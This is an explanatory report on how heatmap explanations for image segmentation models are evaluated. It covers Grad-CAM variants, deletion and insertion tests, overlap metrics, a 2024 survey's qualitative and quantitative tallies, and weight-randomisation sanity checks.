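# Quantitative and qualitative evaluation of explanations for image segmentation models

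## Explaining a segmentation model and judging the explanation

An image segmentation model assigns a class label to every pixel of an image. In a photograph of a street, it labels each pixel as road, car, pedestrian, tree or sky, for example. Hospitals use these models to outline organs and target tissue in scans for radiotherapy planning, where the outlines affect where the radiation goes. The pixels that share a label form a mask. Developers measure a model's accuracy by comparing its predicted masks with annotated masks, which a person makes by outlining the same objects by hand.

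Modern segmentation models are neural networks with up to millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters why a model labelled a given pixel as sky. Explanation methods try to show why, most often with a heatmap that gives each pixel or region of the input an importance value. In *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020) motivate heatmaps as a way to help developers check whether a network depends on quirks of its training images that will not carry over to new ones. This works only if the heatmap describes the network correctly, which is hard to verify.

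### From thousands of outputs to one score

An image classifier gives one answer per image. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A heatmap for the answer "cat" therefore explains a single number, the cat score. A segmentation model computes a set of class scores at every pixel, so a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 sets. The CT scans in *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Brioso, Sichili and colleagues, 2026) average 237 by 512 by 512, or about 62 million voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels.

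A researcher could explain each pixel separately, but the user would then face thousands of heatmaps for one class in one image, as Gipiškis, Tsai and Kurasova (2024) point out in *Explainable AI (XAI) in Image Segmentation in Medicine, Industry, and Beyond*, the first comprehensive survey of the subject. So most methods use a target region, the part of a predicted or annotated mask whose labelling needs explaining, and reduce the model's output there to one number, the region score.

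Vinogradova and colleagues add up the logits of the chosen class over the target region. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, take the mean probability instead. If $p_c(x)_{ij}$ is the probability of class $c$ at pixel $(i,j)$ of image $x$, and $M$ is the target region with $|M|$ pixels, then, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

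$$s_c(x,M)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}p_c(x)_{ij}.$$

Brioso and colleagues try several scores, one of which compares masks rather than probabilities. To compute it, they alter the scan, have the model segment it again, and use the Dice coefficient to measure how much the new predicted mask overlaps the original one.

These scores can differ for the same alteration. A sum grows with the size of the region, unlike a mean, and Dice changes only when pixels change their label. If an alteration lowers a two-class model's probability of sky from 0.95 to 0.55 throughout the target region, the mean probability drops by 42%, but every pixel is still labelled sky and Dice stays at 1. Any score computed only inside the target region also misses pixels elsewhere that flip to the class in question. The choice of mask used to define the region matters too, because an annotated mask can include pixels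 that the model labelled wrongly, where there is little support for the class to explain.

### Two ways to make a heatmap

Gradient methods use the network's internal computations. A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes when another changes slightly. A single backward pass gives the gradient of the region score with respect to every input pixel or the network's internal layers.

The best-known method of this kind is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for convolutional networks such as image classifiers. A convolutional network turns the image into a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map, which gives one weight per map, then adds up the maps using those weights and sets negative totals to zero:

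$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big),\qquad \alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}.$$

Here $y^c$ is the logit of class $c$, $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $N$ is its number of cells, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. In VGG, one of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the feature maps in the last convolutional layer are only 14 by 14, so the heatmap is blurry when enlarged to the size of the image. To apply the method to segmentation, Vinogradova and colleagues replaced $y^c$ with the sum of logits over the target region.

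Perturbation methods change the input and record how the score changes, without using the network's internals. In the simplest version, a grey square slides across the image, and the places where it lowers the score most get the highest importance. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) instead darkens random combinations of regions many times. A pixel's importance is the average score across all the versions in which that pixel stayed visible. Perturbation methods are slow because the model must run again on every altered image. Brioso and colleagues settled on 1,000 to 2,000 altered versions per explanation.

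The two families can produce different heatmaps for the same prediction. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while a grey square removes a whole patch at once, and a network can respond quite differently to the two.

### Measuring overlap

Researchers in this field often use two measures of overlap between masks. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pixels that two masks share by the number that lie in at least one of them. Dice divides twice the number of shared pixels by the sum of the two mask sizes. Both measures range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical masks. For example, if an annotator marks 100 pixels as spleen, the model predicts 80, and the two masks share 60, then IoU is 60/(100 + 80 − 60) = 0.5 and Dice is (2 × 60)/(100 + 80) ≈ 0.67.

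Dice and IoU can each be computed from the other, since Dice = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), and they always rank two predictions the same way when both are compared with the same reference mask. *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026) warns that they can disagree once researchers average over images. A model with an IoU of 0.5 on both of two images has a mean IoU of 0.5 and a mean Dice of 0.67. A model with an IoU of 1.0 on one image and 0.05 on the other has a higher mean IoU, 0.525, but a lower mean Dice, 0.55. The choice between the two metrics is mostly a matter of custom. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) recommends Dice for medical work and notes that researchers in computer vision and biology prefer IoU.

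Which two masks a paper compares deserves more attention. Overlap between the predicted and annotated masks measures the model's accuracy. Overlap between a thresholded heatmap and the annotated mask measures whether the heatmap lies on the annotated region. *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation* (2024) reports a third quantity, called "Dice explained". The model segments an image in which only the highlighted content remains, and Dice compares the result with the model's original prediction. This is a retention test, so the score can be near 1 even when the original prediction is wrong.

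### Faithful, well placed, convincing

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. Researchers had often confused the two. For images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) gives a more concrete requirement, that a faithful heatmap identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. A further property, localisation, is how closely a heatmap coincides with an annotated object.

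The three can differ, as in this example from a street scene. Vinogradova and colleagues trained U-Net, a widely used segmentation network, on street photographs and made a heatmap for the class "sky" with the whole image as the target region. The strongest values fell on a tree. They wrote that the tree "may be highly informative" for predicting sky, but did not test this. Gipiškis and colleagues later cited the picture as a case in which the network detects sky primarily because of the nearby trees, which is a stronger claim than the original experiment supports.

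Suppose the stronger reading is true. Then a heatmap that lies on the tree is faithful, but its localisation is terrible because hardly any of it touches the sky. Its plausibility depends on the viewer. Someone who thinks of how often treetops border the sky in street photographs may find it convincing, while someone else may conclude that the method is broken. A heatmap that filled the sky neatly would seem plausible to nearly everybody but would misdescribe the model. A deletion test can check whether a heatmap is faithful. A researcher removes the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, here the tree, and measures how far the region score for sky falls. An insertion test does the reverse, restoring the top-ranked pixels to a blank or blurred image and measuring how far the score rises.

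In *CanopyFormer*, Fernando, Ginige and colleagues (2026) trained a small forest segmentation model on 3,576 of 5,108 aerial images, adding a penalty that pulled one of its internal attention maps towards the annotated forest mask. An attention map records how strongly a network of this type weights each part of the image, and many researchers display it as a heatmap. With the penalty, the share of annotated forest that the thresholded map covered rose from 0.03 to 0.75, while the model's Dice fell only slightly, from 0.874 to 0.858. For a deletion test, Fernando and colleagues divided each of the 766 test images into 64 patches and removed the 16 with the most attention. This lowered the region score, here the summed forest probability, by 12.1%, whereas removing 16 patches at random lowered it by 33.0%.

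So the map that matched the forest far better did worse than chance at finding what the prediction depended on. The gain in coverage was partly guaranteed because the training penalty rewarded it, and the coverage measure is lenient, since a map that marks every pixel scores a perfect 1. The deletion result also needs careful interpretation. It comes from a single training run, and Fernando and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that neighbouring patches in the interior of a forest provide redundant evidence, so that removing several of them barely lowers the model's score. Even if that is right, the map's ranking is a poor guide to which patches would lower the score if removed.

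Work on image classifiers also suggests that a heatmap can highlight the right region without being faithful to the model. Poolpol and colleagues applied several heatmap methods to a breast MRI classifier. In the malignant case they display, every method that explains a specific class highlighted the lesion, but the same methods scored very differently in deletion tests. The area under the model's confidence curve, which is lower for more faithful heatmaps, was 0.336 for Grad-CAM and about 0.45 for GMAR, against 0.512 for removing patches at random. (These averages include scans without lesions, so they are only loosely comparable with the displayed case.) Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained classifiers so that their heatmaps would agree with object masks. Agreement rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but neither higher agreement nor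 better accuracy reliably made the heatmaps more faithful.

### Nobody has the right answer

A segmentation model's accuracy is comparatively easy to check, because people can see the spleen in a scan and outline it. Their outlines vary, notoriously so in medical images, but they do show the target itself. Annotators cannot mark which pixels the network used, because that depends on the network's internal computation and need not match what a person would use. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) likewise observe in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that annotations exist for a target's location but not for attribution, so a localisation score is a proxy that penalises a faithful heatmap whenever the model uses the target's surroundings. Petsiuk and colleagues had made the point earlier with the example of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises the car partly by the road, comparing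 the heatmap with the car's bounding box penalises the heatmap for correctly highlighting the road.

Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that people should not take part in evaluating faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation is faithful, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they cannot supply correct explanations to compare against. Jacovi and Goldberg add that explanations should cover a model's mistakes as well as its successes. An annotated mask shows what the model should have done, so it is poorly suited to judging an explanation of why the model did something else.

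*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which studies classifiers of aerial and satellite scenes, notes that there is no direct notion of an explanation's error without an absolute ground truth. A strange-looking heatmap may therefore be a wrong description of a sound model or a correct description of a flawed one. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, adds the more worrying case of a sensible-looking heatmap that hides a flawed model. These cases cannot be told apart from the heatmap alone.

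To test whether a heatmap is faithful, researchers check whether removing the pixels it marks as most important lowers the model's score, and whether the heatmap stays largely the same after a trivial change to the image. Building images with a planted cue partly solves the problem of not knowing what a model relies on, because the experimenter knows in advance what the model can use.

People have some idea of what a good explanation looks like for a classifier, but segmentation raises further questions. Gipiškis and colleagues ask whether a segmentation heatmap should cover the entire object or just its boundary, whether the most important features can lie outside the object, and how to interpret a region that the model outlines correctly but assigns to the wrong class.

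The boundary question directly affects scores. If an object is a square of 20 by 20 pixels and a heatmap highlights exactly its outermost ring, 76 of the 400 pixels, the heatmap's IoU with the annotated mask is only 0.19. This score is low even though the ring is where a segmentation model has to separate object from background, and a user who wants to know why the outline runs where it does might want exactly this heatmap. The benchmark of Sakib and colleagues treats strong sensitivity to highlighted pixels outside the target mask as undesirable, whereas in the sky example that sensitivity would be the main finding. The region score is limited in the wrong-class case. If a model outlines a bus perfectly but labels it a truck, the summed truck score within the outline can help explain the label, but it does little to explain why the outline is so good.

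If faithfulness is the aim, most of these questions have no general answer, and perhaps should not have one. The heatmap should highlight the parts of the image that the model's output depends on, whether interior, edge or context (everything outside the target region), and these can differ from one model to the next. Scoring heatmaps against an ideal shape fixed beforehand therefore measures something other than faithfulness.

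### Looking, measuring, and who does it

Papers on explanation usually divide evaluation into qualitative and quantitative. In the 2024 survey by Gipiškis and colleagues, qualitative evaluation commonly means evaluation by people. It includes figures that show several heatmaps side by side for the reader to judge, but also satisfaction scales, trust scales and other questionnaires, even though these produce numbers. When the people asked are experts, there are in practice only two to five of them. Quantitative evaluation involves no human subjects, and a program computes the score, as in a deletion test.

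The *Unifying VXAI* review by Dembinsky and colleagues separates the distinction between looking and measuring from the distinction between human judges and automatic procedures. It divides evaluation into human-grounded and functionality-grounded, where functionality-grounded evaluation uses automatic or nearly automatic metrics. Human-grounded evaluation can be either qualitative or quantitative, so a questionnaire given to a thousand people counts as quantitative, although the survey's scheme would class it as qualitative.

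The survey's labels are workable as long as readers don't take "quantitative" to mean free of human opinion. The IoU between a heatmap and an annotated mask counts as quantitative because a program computes it without a human judge. But a person drew the mask, and someone decided that a good heatmap should resemble it.

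## A 2024 survey: most studies looked and few measured

Gipiškis and colleagues posted a preprint of their survey in May 2024, and the final version appeared in *ICT Express* that December. They searched Google Scholar for words such as "explainable" and "interpretable" combined with "semantic segmentation", "image segmentation" or "dense prediction", then followed citations in both directions. Two tables, one for medicine and one for industry, list studies by subject, dataset and year, and note whether each evaluated its explanations qualitatively or quantitatively.

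The authors conclude from these tables that qualitative evaluation is more common. The totals below were counted for this report from the marks in the published version.

| | Qualitative | Quantitative | Not applicable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 26 | 7 | 0 | 33 |
| Industry | 12 | 4 | 1 | 17 |
| Both, counting each paper once | 37 | 10 | 1 | 48 |

The last row is smaller than the sum of the other two because two papers used both medical scans and everyday photographs and appear in both tables. Of all the papers, 77% have the qualitative mark and 21% have the quantitative one. The remaining paper, on scenes around pedestrians, tries to explain a model's errors rather than the model. It covers errors that IoU and Dice largely miss, such as when a model splits a single bus into three pieces.

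The papers show little sign of a shift towards measurement over time. Of the 21 that first appeared by the end of 2022, 4 have the quantitative mark, compared with 6 of the 27 that appeared later.

According to Gipiškis and colleagues, most of the papers marked "qualitative" only print heatmaps side by side and leave the judgement to the reader. Qualitative evaluation can also mean a careful study with human participants, but questionnaires take resources. The survey describes one experiment with 1,150 participants, which tested explanation methods outside segmentation.

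*Post-Hoc Explainable Semantic Image Segmentation*, a doctoral dissertation (Gipiškis, 2025), describes one example, a study of a model that segments photographs of peaches for a fruit-cutting machine. The study compared gradient heatmaps with heatmaps from Ablation-CAM, which switches off a network's feature maps one at a time and weights each by how far the class score falls. Gipiškis judged the Ablation-CAM heatmaps clearer and less noisy, with their strongest values around the pit. For one badly segmented image, the Ablation-CAM heatmap showed nothing along the seam of the fruit, and Gipiškis took this as an explanation of the error. That explanation is plausible, but a heatmap's clarity is not evidence that it is faithful.

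### What the quantitative papers measured

The ten quantitative papers have little in common except that a program computed the numbers. The table follows the survey's descriptions and adds what each measure is about.

| Study | Measure | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Liver tumours in CT, 2019 | Response of the network to features that people can understand | The segmentation model itself |
| Pancreas in CT, 2021 | Comparison with Grad-CAM and occlusion, including computing time | Largely speed |
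| Brain tumours in MRI, 2021 | Deletion curves | Faithfulness |
| Brain vessels in MRI, 2022 | Infidelity and sensitivity | Faithfulness and stability |
| Breast tumours in mammograms, 2023 | Image entropy and pixel flipping | Simplicity and faithfulness |
| Everyday photographs, 2023 | Deletion curves for selected images | Faithfulness |
| Street scenes and everyday photographs, 2023 | Context scores for concepts inside the network | The model's use of context |
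| Polyps, lung scans and everyday photographs, 2023 | Match between predicted masks and the habits of individual annotators | Agreement with people |
| Tumours in PET and CT, 2023 | None named | Unclear |
| Satellite images and street scenes, 2023 | None named | Unclear |

A deletion curve plots the score as a deletion test removes more and more of the image, and pixel flipping is closely related. Infidelity measures how badly a heatmap predicts the change in output when the input changes. Sensitivity measures how much the heatmap changes when the input changes slightly. Entropy describes how widely a heatmap spreads its values.

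Going by these descriptions, only four of the ten papers tested whether a heatmap reflects what the model depends on. That is four out of 48, but the true number may be somewhat higher because the survey names no metric for two papers and describes a third only briefly.

A good result on one of these measures is weak evidence of good results on the others. For example, a method that drew the same small bright spot in the middle of every image, whatever the model, would produce perfectly stable heatmaps with low entropy. Low entropy is usually considered good because simple heatmaps are easier to read. The heatmaps would also score well for localisation on photographs with the object in the centre. But the method would fail a deletion test on objects elsewhere in the image, because removing the spot would barely affect the region score.

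Even two papers that report deletion curves may not be comparable. In the study of everyday photographs, Gipiškis shows curves for images of an aeroplane and a dog, made by covering squares of 30 by 30 pixels and then of 50 by 50. Another curve for the aeroplane uses black squares of 10 by 10. The study found that the size and colour of the squares can affect the heatmaps. It also found that covering parts of the input changes the scores of segmentation models less than those of classifiers, which may make it harder to tell a good heatmap from a bad one.

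Software has made it easier to produce heatmaps than to score them. According to Gipiškis and colleagues, Captum, an explanation library for the machine-learning framework PyTorch, had only two metrics in 2024, infidelity and sensitivity. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists ten explanation methods that Captum supports.

### The trouble with one mark per paper

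Some papers evaluated explanations both visually and with measurements, which a single mark cannot show. One study in the industry table used attention maps to explain a model for self-driving cars. Gipiškis and colleagues mark it qualitative, but in their text they describe its analysis as both qualitative and quantitative and mention an average AUC-ROC, which measures how well a score separates two groups, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The study of everyday photographs also did both. It is marked quantitative, although its evaluation was mainly visual, with deletion curves for selected images.

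At least three more of the survey's "qualitative" labels are debatable. One study of skin lesions computes the difference between a heatmap and the annotated mask and uses it in training. A paper on medical scans scores a network's internal features by their Dice overlap with the annotated mask. Both measures fit the survey's definition of quantitative evaluation.

The third case concerns adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to mislead a model. According to the dissertation, Gipiškis altered 25 peach photographs so that the predicted cutting line moved one pixel further each time, up to the edge of the image. At each step, Gipiškis compared the new heatmap with the original using the structural similarity index, which equals 1 for identical images. Most values were between 0.1 and 0.3. They were much higher when Gipiškis first reduced the heatmaps to two levels,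 so a routine processing step made the same explanations look far more stable. A low value is not necessarily a fault, because a faithful heatmap ought to change when the predicted mask moves. The survey marks this work as qualitative, although it involved much more measurement than deletion curves for an aeroplane and a dog.

Moving all four papers to the quantitative column would change the totals from 37 qualitative and 10 quantitative to 33 and 14. Qualitative evaluation would still be more than twice as common, so the survey's main finding would still hold.

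The tables also omit some papers that the survey discusses elsewhere, such as the one by Vinogradova and colleagues that adapted Grad-CAM to segmentation. Another is a 2023 study that adapted several heatmap methods to satellite images of buildings and compared them by the drop in segmentation score and by a new entropy-based metric. The 48 papers are therefore a large but incomplete sample of the literature up to early 2024.

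A bigger limitation is that the marks do not show how good an evaluation was. They leave out how many images the researchers used, which region score they chose, and whether they compared their heatmaps with random ones. Curves for two photographs get the same mark as a test on thousands of scans would.

### No dedicated paper and no agreed metric

Gipiškis and colleagues knew of no paper devoted solely to evaluating explanations in image segmentation when they wrote their 2024 survey. The few studies that measured explanations discussed metrics only in their results sections. The survey also found no consensus on which metrics matter most, largely because concepts such as explainability are hard to define formally. Gipiškis's dissertation, defended in June 2025, repeats both statements.

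The first statement is now out of date. In March 2026, Sakib and colleagues published a benchmark for segmentation heatmaps that covers faithfulness, stability, running time and the influence of highlighted pixels outside the target region. Also in 2026, Brioso and colleagues compared several region scores for explanations of CT segmentation. The 2025 paper *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* also focuses on evaluation, but for classifiers.

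Everyday practice may have changed less. Sakib and colleagues still describe segmentation heatmaps as "almost always judged by visual plausibility", nearly two years after the survey's preprint. The survey also found little research on explaining segmentation transformers, which are networks built around attention. Some newer work on attention maps includes computed scores, such as the coverage and deletion results of Fernando and colleagues.

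The second statement still holds, even for faithfulness alone. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (November 2026), which is not specific to segmentation, finds that existing criteria rank explanations differently. It breaks a criterion down into three choices: which comparisons to make, how to assess each one, and how to combine the assessments into one number.

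This scheme helps show how two of the survey's metrics differ. A deletion test compares the original image with versions that lack the top-ranked pixels, assesses each version by its region score, and typically combines the scores into the area under a curve. Infidelity compares the original with randomly altered versions, assesses the gap between the change the heatmap predicts and the change that occurs, and averages the gaps. The deletion test depends only on the order of the pixels, while infidelity also depends on the size of the heatmap's values. Squaring every value in a heatmap of positive numbers therefore leaves the deletion result the same but can change the infidelity.

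### Later reviews of medical imaging

Newer reviews of explanation in medicine discuss evaluation more, but little of that discussion concerns segmentation. Dagnaw and colleagues list published applications by type of image. Their tables for microscopy and for optical images, such as photographs of skin and scans of the retina, contain 54 entries in total, only two of which involve segmentation.

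They describe six metrics for heatmaps. Three measure localisation:

- Relevance mass accuracy is the share of a heatmap's total importance that falls inside the annotated region.
- Relevance rank accuracy takes as many top-ranked pixels as the region contains and reports the share of them that lie inside it.
- The pointing game checks only whether the single highest value is inside.

These metrics can give different results for the same heatmap. Suppose an annotator outlines a tumour of 100 pixels. A heatmap with 60% of its importance inside the outline scores 0.6 on the first metric. The same heatmap scores 0.7 on the second if 70 of its 100 top-ranked pixels are inside the outline, and counts as a miss on the third if its highest value lies just outside.

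The other three are the deletion test, the insertion test and the area over the perturbation curve, which is the average fall in the model's confidence as the most important regions are removed step by step. Dagnaw and colleagues define all three by a classifier's confidence, so anyone applying them to segmentation must first choose a region score. The list contains no measure of stability.

Studies with human judges also have problems. *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts* (Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 papers from 2018 to 2023, selected from 5,295 search results, in which medical professionals assessed explanations. Most of the papers concern classification, and some combine it with segmentation. Most involved ten or fewer specialists. In 24 papers the specialists only gave opinions, such as on the quality of the explanation, and in the other 18 they made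 decisions about patient cases. None of the researchers had registered their plans in advance, and 29 papers contain no test of statistical significance.

Half of the papers report a positive effect, but Babakov and colleagues consider many of these results poorly justified. In 16 papers, the specialists saw only one explanation method, with no comparison to other methods or to unaided doctors. A favourable rating in such a study cannot show that the explanation helped or that another heatmap would have done worse.

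The questions also focused more on plausibility and practical value than on faithfulness. Fourteen papers included questions about usefulness, 13 about clinical relevance, and only three about whether the explanation was correct.

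## Judging heatmaps by eye: Seg-Grad-CAM and Seg-XRes-CAM

Vinogradova and colleagues introduced Seg-Grad-CAM, one of the best-known heatmap methods for segmentation, in 2020 with two pictures and no measurements. In *Seg-XRes-CAM*, Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau (2023) corrected a flaw in the method. They supported the correction mainly with side-by-side heatmaps, plus a few numbers for two images.

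### What averaging throws away

The target region $M$ in Seg-Grad-CAM can be one pixel, one object or the whole image. Each feature map $A^k$ gets a single weight, the gradient of the region's summed logits averaged over the map's $N$ cells:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,v}G^k_{uv},\qquad G^k_{uv}=\frac{\partial}{\partial A^k_{uv}}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}y^c_{ij}.$$

The method multiplies every cell of the map by that one weight, so the heatmap doesn't show where the gradient was. Suppose a feature map has four cells, with a value of 4 in the top left and bottom right and 0 in the other two. The target region is in the bottom right, and only the bottom-right cell affects its score, with a gradient of 1. The average gradient is 1/4, so the heatmap gets a value of 1 in both corners, although the top-left cell had no effect on the score. Averaging can also remove evidence, because if the gradient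 is +1 in one half of a map and −1 in the other, the weight is zero and the map contributes nothing to the heatmap.

Seg-XRes-CAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead. In the four-cell example, this gives 4 in the bottom right and 0 everywhere else. The general formula lets the user choose how much spatial detail to keep:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{Up}\big[\mathrm{Pool}(G^k)\big]\odot A^k\Big).$$

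Here Pool summarises the gradients in each window by their mean or maximum, Up enlarges the result to the original size, and ⊙ multiplies cell by cell. A window of one cell leaves the gradients unchanged, as in HiResCAM, an earlier method for classifiers. Taking the mean over a window as large as the feature map gives Seg-Grad-CAM.

Both teams mostly used feature maps from the bottleneck, the most compressed layer in the middle of the network. Each cell there summarises a wide area of the image, so even a precisely located bright cell does not show which part of that area mattered. If a tree influenced the label "sky" through a bottleneck cell located in the sky, Seg-XRes-CAM would highlight the sky.

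### The images and the conclusions

In their first picture, Vinogradova and colleagues explain a single pixel that the network labelled "Flat", a class that includes road. The heatmap mostly highlights similar pixels of the same class, which they called plausible. They also noted that the heatmap can extend beyond the pixel's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect the output at that pixel, so some of what looked plausible may have been unable to affect the label. The second picture is the one of the sky and the tree. From these two pictures they concluded that their method gives "reasonable visual explanations", and they left a quantitative test on synthetic images to future work.

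Hasany and colleagues compared Seg-Grad-CAM and Seg-XRes-CAM on four targets: a point on a car, one of several birds, part of a stomach and part of a liver. The car and bird images came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and the organ images came from CT scans. They also showed heatmaps from RISE, which needs no gradients, unlike the other two methods, and was run with 2,000 random masks per explanation. They found that Seg-Grad-CAM showed "little awareness" of the region it was supposed to explain, while Seg-XRes-CAM was more localised and agreed better with RISE.

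The flaw follows from the formula, so no pictures are needed to show it. But only experiments can show whether the more localised heatmap is also more faithful, and the evidence for that is thin. The authors judged the agreement with RISE by eye and computed no similarity score. Hiding an object also usually stops a model from segmenting it, so RISE is likely to highlight the target whatever else it highlights. A fake method that just coloured in the target region might have agreed with RISE equally well.

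Hasany and colleagues also argue that the top left of an image is unlikely to affect a region in the bottom right. That is reasonable for many convolutional networks. But one of their three models, UNETR, has a transformer encoder, which lets distant parts of the image influence each other directly.

The numbers come from a small retention test on one of the birds and on a woman in another photograph. Taking the maximum gradient in each window kept more of the image than taking the mean and led to higher Dice scores. With the mean, the model sometimes failed completely to find the bird again. The authors acknowledge that their heatmaps are often too fine to contain enough evidence for the prediction, and that the user still has to choose the layer, window and pooling type.

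Papers still often present such methods with side-by-side pictures. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (Rheude et al., 2024) shows its Seg-HiRes-Grad CAM next to Seg-Grad-CAM for traffic signs and cars.

### Why looking is still worthwhile

Looking at heatmaps can reveal things that nobody thought to measure. For example, the sky heatmap suggested that the network might use trees to recognise sky, which a score for the heatmap would not have done. Such dependences are plausible, since *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (2019) describes context as often one of the main cues for segmentation networks.

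Visual inspection can also expose flaws in an explanation method. While covering parts of photographs with squares, Gipiškis noticed that the network sometimes treated a black square as an extension of the object, especially against a light background. The heatmap then showed the effect of adding the square as well as the effect of losing the pixels underneath. Someone who saw only the final score would probably have missed this.

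Visual inspection also needs no metric, which helps when the available metrics rank methods differently, although viewers still apply their own standards without stating them. The heatmap also has to make sense to the person reading it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that a complete list of a model's parameters would be an entirely faithful explanation, but nobody could understand it.

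All this makes looking a good way to find problems and form hypotheses. It is much less suited to showing that a method works.

### How a picture can mislead

Neither Vinogradova and colleagues nor Hasany and colleagues say how they chose their images. An author with hundreds of heatmaps can nearly always find four good ones. Even with randomly chosen images, four successes would be weak evidence, because a method that looks better than its rival only half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of looking better on all four.

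The choice of layer gives the author even more freedom. Vinogradova and colleagues found that early layers of their network produced heatmaps resembling edges, while heatmaps from the bottleneck towards the output looked increasingly like the predicted mask. They preferred the bottleneck as "more informative", a judgement they also made by eye.

There is a simple reason why the last layers give such tidy results. In a standard U-Net, the final step computes the logit at each pixel as a weighted sum of the last feature maps, $y^c_{ij}=b+\sum_k w_kA^k_{ij}$, where $b$ is a constant. The gradient of the region score is then $w_k$ inside the target region and zero outside, so $\alpha_k^c=w_k|M|/N$. Putting this into the Seg-Grad-CAM formula gives

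$$L^c_{uv}=\frac{|M|}{N}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(y^c_{uv}-b\big).$$

The heatmap is just the model's logits, shifted and rescaled, with the negative values removed. It lines up with the object whenever the prediction does, but it contains no information about which parts of the image led to that prediction.

*Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025) takes its heatmaps from the final decoder feature maps and describes them as highlighting the regions that contribute to the polyp's segmentation "rather than background artifacts". But a heatmap from so late in the network could look clean even if the model relied heavily on the background, because earlier layers would already have mixed background information into the features at the polyp.

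Colours can also mislead. Researchers often stretch a heatmap so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. When Gipiškis covered parts of an image and recorded the Dice score, the scores for most images differed only slightly, often just in the third decimal place. The unstretched heatmap was almost uniform. Stretching gave it a full range of colours and increased the spread of its values by two to three orders of magnitude. A stretched heatmap has the same range whether its Dice scores run from 0.971 to 0.974 or from 0.2 to 0.9, so a viewer cannot tell whether the brightest region matters a lot or hardly at all.

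The problem can also arise within one image. *A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model* (2026) uses Grad-CAM to check whether a brain tumour model relies on "clinically plausible image regions". It computes a heatmap for each block of the scan, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and joins the blocks. If each block is scaled separately, as the description suggests, equally bright spots in two blocks can represent very different amounts of evidence.

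People also tend to prefer heatmaps that match their expectations. Gipiškis and colleagues cite this confirmation bias as a known criticism, because viewers may rate an appealing but incorrect explanation above a more accurate one. The bias is particularly strong for segmentation, where the predicted mask is usually displayed next to the heatmap and gives viewers an idea of what the heatmap should look like.

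### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) developed a test of whether a heatmap depends on the model at all. They worked with image classifiers, not segmentation models. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and made a new heatmap at each stage. For Inception v3, a large network trained on photographs, this took 17 stages. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a heatmap that explained its decisions should have changed completely.

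The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced nearly the same map throughout. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM heatmap by the one from guided backpropagation.

The results for two other methods were harder to interpret. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and integrated gradients does something similar after adding up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. With both methods, the outline of a bird in the example image remained visible after several stages of scrambling. This is because the product is zero wherever a pixel is zero, whatever the gradient, so the shape of the image shows through. The rank correlation between the old and new heatmaps stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, but it fell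 to zero almost immediately when they counted positive and negative importance separately.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new classifiers until these had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. On new images the classifiers did no better than guessing. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still assigned positive importance to most of the digit. They also showed that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no model, can produce images that closely resemble some heatmaps. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a heatmap may take it as evidence that the classifier recognised the bird.

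*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), also about classifiers, showed that the outcome of the weight test depends on the task. If an image contains one object on a plain background, a trained and a random network may both produce a heatmap of that object, since there is little else to highlight. The study therefore used images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed the test on these images. Similar heatmaps before and after scrambling the weights may therefore partly reflect the choice of images.

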